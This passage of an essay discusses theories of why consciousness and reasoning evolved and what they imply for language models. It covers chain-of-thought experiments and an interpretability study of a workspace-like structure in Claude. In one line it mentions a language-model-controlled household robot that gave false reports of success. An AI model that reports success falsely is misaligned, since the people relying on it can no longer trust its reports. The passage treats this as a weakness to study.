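Experiments support part of this. People who imagine the other side's point of view do better in negotiations, and conscious thinking suffers when an experimenter prevents inner speech. But mental practice also improves skill in almost every popular sport, which has little to do with communication, and the rats at the fork seem to simulate routes without culture. Language and culture may have greatly extended an older ability to simulate, but they are unlikely to be the reason it first evolved.

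Andrews and Miller (2025) give a different social account, which concerns felt experience in much earlier animals. In *The social origins of consciousness*, they argue that animals already lived in groups before the Cambrian explosion, about 530 million years ago, when muscles, eyes and more flexible behaviour appeared. Faster and less predictable animals would have lost track of one another. Those that felt bad when separated from the group and good when they rejoined it would have paid more attention to their companions and stayed together.

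As evidence, Andrews and Miller cite preference tests in which animals of many species accept bodily pain to avoid social pain. These tests show how strongly animals want company, but an unfelt drive to approach others might have kept the groups together just as well. The two social accounts are compatible, since one is about how feelings first became useful and the other is about why humans reflect.

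### Reasoning as a means of winning arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a narrower social function in their 2011 paper *Why Do Humans Reason?*. They argued that reasoning evolved to persuade other people with arguments and to evaluate the arguments they make. Speakers can mislead, so listeners need a way to test what they hear, and speakers need a way to convince listeners who don't trust them.

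This would explain why people are much better at finding support for their opinions than at finding objections. The bias is useful to someone trying to win an argument, but it is a serious fault in someone working alone to discover the truth. It does less harm in a group, where people who disagree will look for the objections.

Mercier and Sperber drew on experiments with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten solves such a puzzle alone, but in one experiment that let people discuss it, most groups solved it.

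The journal published replies alongside the paper. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, objected that people also need reasoning to think about possibilities and future consequences, not just to argue. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran suggested as a compromise that reasoning may have taken its form from dialogue, but that its function is to help people decide what to do.

The success of groups fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, but it doesn't establish why reasoning evolved. A present use can differ from the original one, as Fitch and colleagues illustrate with feathers, which dinosaurs had before any of them could fly. Groups would do better even if reasoning had evolved for private planning and people later learned to compare their conclusions. The theory's best support is the bias, which reasoning ought not to have if it evolved for private planning. Masicampo and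 Baumeister don't have to choose between argument and planning, because they treat argument as one of several cultural uses of conscious thought.

### Learning, choosing and making sense of the past

Fitch and colleagues sort the proposals in the theme issue by whether consciousness helps an animal with the future (prospective), the present (in-the-moment) or the past (retrospective). They think many of the proposals may be correct about different aspects of consciousness.

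The best-known prospective account comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who connect felt experience with what they call unlimited associative learning. Simple associative learning links one signal with one result, such as a smell with food. Unlimited associative learning is far more open-ended, so an animal might learn that a new combination of colour and smell means food, although neither does alone, and then use that combination to learn about something else. To do this, the animal must combine its senses, memory, feelings of good and bad, and control of its own actions. Ginsburg and Jablonka find such learning in vertebrates, some arthropods (the group that includes insects) and cephalopods, and think it first appeared in the Cambrian.

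They offer it as a marker of minimal felt experience, so an animal that learns this way is probably conscious. Even if the marker is reliable, it doesn't prove that the feeling makes the learning possible. Lars Chittka and colleagues, who study insects, doubt that consciousness is linked to associative learning, though they accept that felt emotions can improve learning.

Evidence from people is mixed on whether learning requires consciousness. Shea and Frith cite experiments in which people learned to choose rewarding options from signals they had not consciously seen. They also cite a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, some of whom could learn that one event predicts another when the two overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them. In another paper in the theme issue, Léa Moncoucy and colleagues rely on work suggesting that even fairly simple learning requires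 consciousness. The conflict is hard to resolve because researchers disagree about how to establish that a person was unaware of a signal.

Tecumseh Fitch's own proposal is that consciousness helps the brain learn from past decisions to make better ones in future. Suppose a hunter chooses a path, waits too long behind a tree and then steps on a dry branch, and the deer runs off. To do better next time, his brain has to work out which decision was to blame. Fitch suggests that consciousness broadcasts each decision and its outcome to all the brain circuits that contributed to it, so that each can adjust. Consciousness presents decisions one at a time, which would help the brain keep them apart.

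*Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020) similarly connects consciousness with finding the faulty step in a multi-step plan. In both cases a useful computation is easy to identify, but it is less clear why that computation should feel like anything. As Shea and Frith argue more generally, the brain could in principle carry out the same computation on unconscious information.

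In-the-moment accounts start with an animal that is hungry, thirsty and in danger at the same time. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest that feeling good or bad gives the animal a common scale for comparing these needs. Hermit crabs, for example, weigh many factors when they decide whether to change shells or fight for one. Roundworms also balance competing needs, but so inflexibly that Brown and Birch see no reason to credit them with feelings. On this account, feelings play a role in decisions that may involve no deliberation.

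### Whether consciousness has a function of its own

All these accounts assume that natural selection favoured consciousness for something it does. The nineteenth-century biologist Thomas Huxley instead compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine operates but which does nothing to move the train. His comparison implies both that consciousness is a by-product, which selection did not favour for its own sake, and that it is an epiphenomenon, which has no effects at all. The first claim does not imply the second, because a by-product can still have effects.

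*The evolution of human-type consciousness* (2025) proposes that human-type consciousness arose as a by-product of a mechanism for innovation in mammals. It emphasises how badly conscious control compares with unconscious control, which handles many signals at once while consciousness deals slowly with one or a few. This would be a strange design if consciousness had evolved to control action, but it is less strange if consciousness evolved for new situations, where there is no practised response.

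In *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018) argue against the stronger claim that conscious thought has no effects. They point out that Libet told his participants not to plan their movements, which excluded the kind of thinking most likely to matter. They also cite experiments that randomly assigned people to think in different ways. For example, people who formed a specific plan for when and how to act were more likely to carry it out. Finally, they find it implausible that conscious thought would have evolved without any benefit, because the brain activity behind it uses a lot of energy.

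These arguments give good reason to think that deliberate thought does something, but weaker reason to think that the accompanying feeling does. An instruction to make a plan changes both what the brain computes and what the person experiences, and the brain needs the energy for the computation whether or not the experience adds anything to it.

William James made an argument in 1890 that applies more directly to feelings, and Andrews and Miller build on it. Feelings generally match what is good or bad for the body. Burning hurts, for example, and breathing when short of air is a relief. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, natural selection could not have produced this match, and burning might just as well have felt delightful. Someone who thinks feelings have no effect has to explain the match another way, for instance by supposing that a brain state that makes an animal withdraw is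 bound to feel unpleasant.

In the theme issue, Irina Mikhalevich adds that the answer may differ between kinds of experience. Seeing colours might be an adaptation while feeling pleasure and pain is a by-product of it, or the reverse. To find out, researchers would need to know which animals have each kind of experience, and they have no agreed test for either.

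## Whether human deliberation is a guide to what machines need

In February 2019, OpenAI published samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model. The samples read smoothly when skimmed, but many made no sense. A mock press release about newly discovered unicorns mentioned their distinctive horn, then described them as having four horns. In a scene from Middle-earth, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk.

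One early reader found these mistakes surprisingly easy to miss, and concluded that GPT-2 could already pass for a person if the judge wasn't concentrating. The reader had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, though most couldn't solve a simple maths problem, so fluent conversation evidently takes little reasoning. On this view, machine learning had mastered effortless pattern recognition but still lacked effortful attention and explicit reasoning.

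The examples are now outdated. GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 steps, each of which had to fit everything before it. Longer deliberation doesn't account for all of the improvement. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Writing out the reasoning helped, but ChatGPT models solved most of the puzzles even when told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. They may have learned the trick from published versions, but so have many people who answer such puzzles at once. The point about careless readers holds up better, since fluent text is still poor evidence of the reasoning behind it.

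The 2019 view leads naturally to an argument for giving language models a planner:

1. Deliberation is what makes people generally intelligent.
2. It does this by letting them plan.
3. Language models already have the counterpart of everything in the human mind except deliberation.
4. Adding something that does the same job as deliberation would therefore give them general intelligence.

### What people do without deliberating

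A lot of skilled human behaviour involves little deliberation. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom compared options, so their planning involved hardly any search. They recognised the kind of fire and thought of one suitable action. Sometimes they imagined carrying it out to check that it would work before giving the order.

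The commanders had years of experience, however, much as Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network had billions of examples scored by a chess engine that used search. Intuition is most reliable where someone has practised a lot and seen the results. General intelligence also has to cover situations that nobody has practised, where deliberation is more useful. Deliberation may well be necessary for general intelligence, but it isn't enough by itself, because a system with poor intuitions would have poor options to deliberate about.

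Deliberation can also make people worse at a task. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models, with and without a chain of thought, on larger versions of six tasks where psychologists had found this effect. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognise strings that follow a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
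| Pick out a face seen before | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spot a logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge the water level in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four flats | 80% | 87% |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn to do this without being able to explain how, and some studies find that they do worse when told to look for rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, got 57.7 per cent right on a subset of the problems, where guessing would get 50 per cent. GPT-4o answered the same problems directly and got 94 per cent. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over lines of reasoning, raised GPT-4o's score only from about 62.5 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought to 64.6, as might be expected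 if verbal reasoning is the wrong way to approach the task.

In the task with exceptions, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got the whole list right by the second or third round. With a chain of thought, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule. Prompts that firmly told the models to match the licence plates removed this disadvantage, so the problem was what the models reasoned about.

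Reasoning did not consistently hurt on the remaining tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between people and models. The people who struggled with logical inconsistencies had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains a great deal of it. People judge the tilted cups better when they imagine the movement, which the models probably can't do in the same way. In the original study of flats, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberating, though a large replication attempt by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no such advantage. A language model has every statement available in its context, so it has less need to rely on an overall impression.

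A chain of thought hurt performance on the six tasks much more than it would on tasks chosen at random. None of 100,000 random samples from an earlier collection of comparisons showed as large an average drop. Human psychology is therefore a useful guide to where models will fail if people and models share a limitation, such as having to put a face into words, but a poor one where their memory, training or bodies differ.

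These were models from 2024, but later work also finds that more reasoning can hurt. *BrainBench* (2026) finds that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, because models replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation was correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Harder questions could explain both, but limiting the length of deliberation also improved results. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

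Some evidence also suggests that step-by-step reasoning has similar benefits for people and language models. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave both a new kind of word analogy. Misleading similarities in meaning made both perform worse and led people to work through the problem in steps. The researchers left open whether step-by-step reasoning helps people and models for the same reason.

### What to add if deliberation is not mainly for planning

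The proposal to add a planner assumes that deliberation is valuable because it enables planning. If deliberation evolved for escaping predators or finding food, a world model and a search program are reasonable additions. The other accounts of why deliberation evolved suggest different additions.

If reasoning evolved for argument, as Mercier and Sperber propose, it might be better to give a language model other models to argue with. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model read one another's answers and revise their own, which improved accuracy on arithmetic and other questions. But discussion helps people largely because they disagree, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Even the eight different models in Iyengar's tests often accepted the same wrong answers. Models in a debate may therefore need different training or information.

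Fitch proposes that consciousness helps the brain learn from its past decisions. This suggests that machines may need memory and credit assignment (working out which decision caused a success or failure). R1's training assigned credit only crudely. A system that remembered its decisions for weeks and could identify the bad ones might improve a great deal without searching any further ahead.

An engineer could add all of these, but the accounts differ on which to try first and what would count as success. Knowing what deliberation evolved for wouldn't settle what machines need, since deliberation may now be useful for something else.

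### What else language models lack

The claim that language models have everything but deliberation is the weakest part of the argument. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner says that a model trained only on text also lacks, among other things, memories that last from one session to the next, a single stable point of view, long-term goals, something like a visual imagination, emotional reactions and the ability to keep a long plan on track. A model can imitate these in its text. For example, it can write an angry reply to an insult, but the anger disappears if the user deletes the insult from the prompt.

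His list best describes early models such as GPT-3, and he accepts that developers have since added some of these parts. Many current models process images, and agents keep notes. But the gaps in lasting memory and judgement remain, and neither is only a lack of deliberation.

Buckner himself proposes nearly the opposite of this claim. He thinks a language model corresponds to a person's language faculty and could serve as inner speech in a larger system. Inner speech is a large part of human deliberation, so on his account the language model would supply some of the deliberation but lack the rest of the mind.

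The idea goes back to a disagreement between two psychologists about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget saw it as an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them control their own behaviour and gradually became muttering, then silent speech. A child learning to tie her shoes has to remember the order of the steps, look at the right part of the lace and stick to the task. A rhyme about a rabbit's ears helps with all three, but only because the child can already see the laces and move her fingers.

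In a machine, the language model would similarly describe the problem and keep the steps in order, while other networks handled vision, memory, imagination and movement. Buckner's example of an imagination module is a 2017 DeepMind system that predicted the results of possible moves in Sokoban. The household robot that Shaji and colleagues put under a language model's control was a simple version of this arrangement. The robot's false reports of success show a weakness, since inner speech can coordinate the other parts only if they correct its mistakes.

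A reasoning model's chain of thought also resembles talking to oneself. Reasoning models already deliberate in text well enough to solve many problems that earlier models couldn't. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that language models lack deliberation, though how well they deliberate is still an open question.

### A workspace that nobody designed

Some researchers have tried to copy a more specific feature of human thought. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace", where all the processes can read it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that this system evolved so that the specialised processes could combine flexibly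 to perform new tasks, which would make planning only one of its uses.

In his 2017 paper *The Consciousness Prior*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed building a similar bottleneck into neural networks. An attention mechanism would select a few elements from a much larger unconscious state, and these would influence everything the network did next. The "prior" is the assumption, built into the learning system, that people can say many useful and true things about the world using only a few concepts at a time. The sentence "if you drop the glass, it will break" ignores nearly everything else in the room and is still almost always right. A network that had to work with so few concepts at once might learn more useful ones.

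Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that something similar developed in Anthropic's Claude models without anyone building it in. They looked for the parts of a model's activations that are ready to be put into words. For each layer *l* they calculated

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

where h_l(t) stands for the activations at layer *l* for token *t*. This measures how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged it over a thousand prompts to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. Combining the result with the model's output weights gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. A model whose activations point strongly in the "spider" direction is disposed to mention spiders if the occasion arises.

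About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the right answer for the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

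Another experiment separated flexible from routine uses of the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

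The researchers also suppressed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Suppression harmed performance on school maths less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

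This is good evidence that a language model can develop a division between flexible and routine processing through training alone. The J-space was present before the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the method can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and in a broader test that used one swap across many kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Anthropic studied its own models. However, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes an independent replication of some of the findings, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind carried out on a model from outside Anthropic.

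The resemblance to the brain is also incomplete. A person can develop a thought silently for as long as she likes, because activity in the brain keeps circulating. A transformer has to write tokens to deliberate for longer than one forward pass. But it can look up its earlier activations exactly, while human working memory fades within seconds.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Suppressing the J-space made the models use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experience and that of a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so it affects how they write about experience in general.

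### Whether deliberation needs a separate mechanism

In her University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) argues that any intelligent system needs two kinds of process. She matches neural networks to System 1 and symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules, to System 2. She considers what a system can achieve with limited memory, time and data, and concludes that a neural network has to interact with a System 2 component.

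Some problems need more steps than one forward pass allows, but the slow process that solves them doesn't have to be a symbolic program. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can in principle do both the fast and the slow work by writing down its steps. Anyone who equates all neural networks with System 1 is therefore assuming much of what they need to prove.

Human deliberation may work this way too. Each step in a long calculation is a quick intuition, such as recalling that seven eights are 56. Deliberation is slow because it takes many such steps and people have to keep track of them, sometimes on paper. System 2 would then be a way of using System 1 repeatedly.

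An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, or about a quarter of a million generations. That seems too short for evolution to produce a completely new kind of thinking. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', but they have no obviously new part that could be responsible for deliberation. The areas most involved in it consist of fairly ordinary brain tissue, which is adaptable. In people blind from birth, for example, areas that normally handle vision process other senses. So deliberation probably came from enlarging what apes already had, and making language models larger might produce it as well.

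The argument has a serious problem because it assumes that deliberation appeared after humans and chimpanzees separated, but rats seem to represent possible routes before they choose one. If deliberation is that old, evolution had far more than seven million years to produce a special mechanism for it, and apes would have inherited the mechanism. The short time since the separation would then explain only why humans deliberate so much better. Dehaene and Naccache take a similar view, that humans share a workspace with other animals and that this workspace acquired a language-like system of symbols during human evolution.

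The comparison with language models is also weak because evolution enlarged a brain that already controlled a body, pursued goals and remembered events, which is a very different starting point from a text predictor. Humans also acquired language and culture, so some of their advantage comes from what they learn from other people. R1 and Claude provide better evidence that deliberation needs no separate mechanism. R1 learned to re-examine its reasoning without a search program, and Claude developed the J-space without a module for it.

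### A design shaped by biological limits

Even a complete account of human deliberation would describe only one way to build an intelligent system, and evolution had to work within limits that engineers don't face. Neurons are slow, and working memory holds about three or four items. A person choosing between four flats can't keep 48 facts about them in mind, so she considers a few at a time. A computer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and keep only the best result, which no animal can do with its brain. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints favoured special cells with long connections for the workspace. Claude's J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model, so very different machinery can serve the same function.

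Some similarities may still reflect what the problem requires, which would explain why mammals and octopuses seem to have evolved memory for events separately. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the J-space, that learning systems develop such a structure under the right pressures. But language models, unlike octopuses, learn from text that people wrote, much of it the product of human deliberation, so they may have picked up a human way of organising thought instead of developing it independently.

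Reasoning models come closest to a direct test of whether adding deliberation is enough. R1's training greatly improved its mathematics, yet the model still retained nothing between conversations. A defender of the argument could reply that a chain of thought is not yet a true equivalent of human deliberation, citing the four-in-a-row experiment, in which the models' deeper analysis hardly affected their moves. Testing that reply would require specifying in advance what a true equivalent must be able to do.
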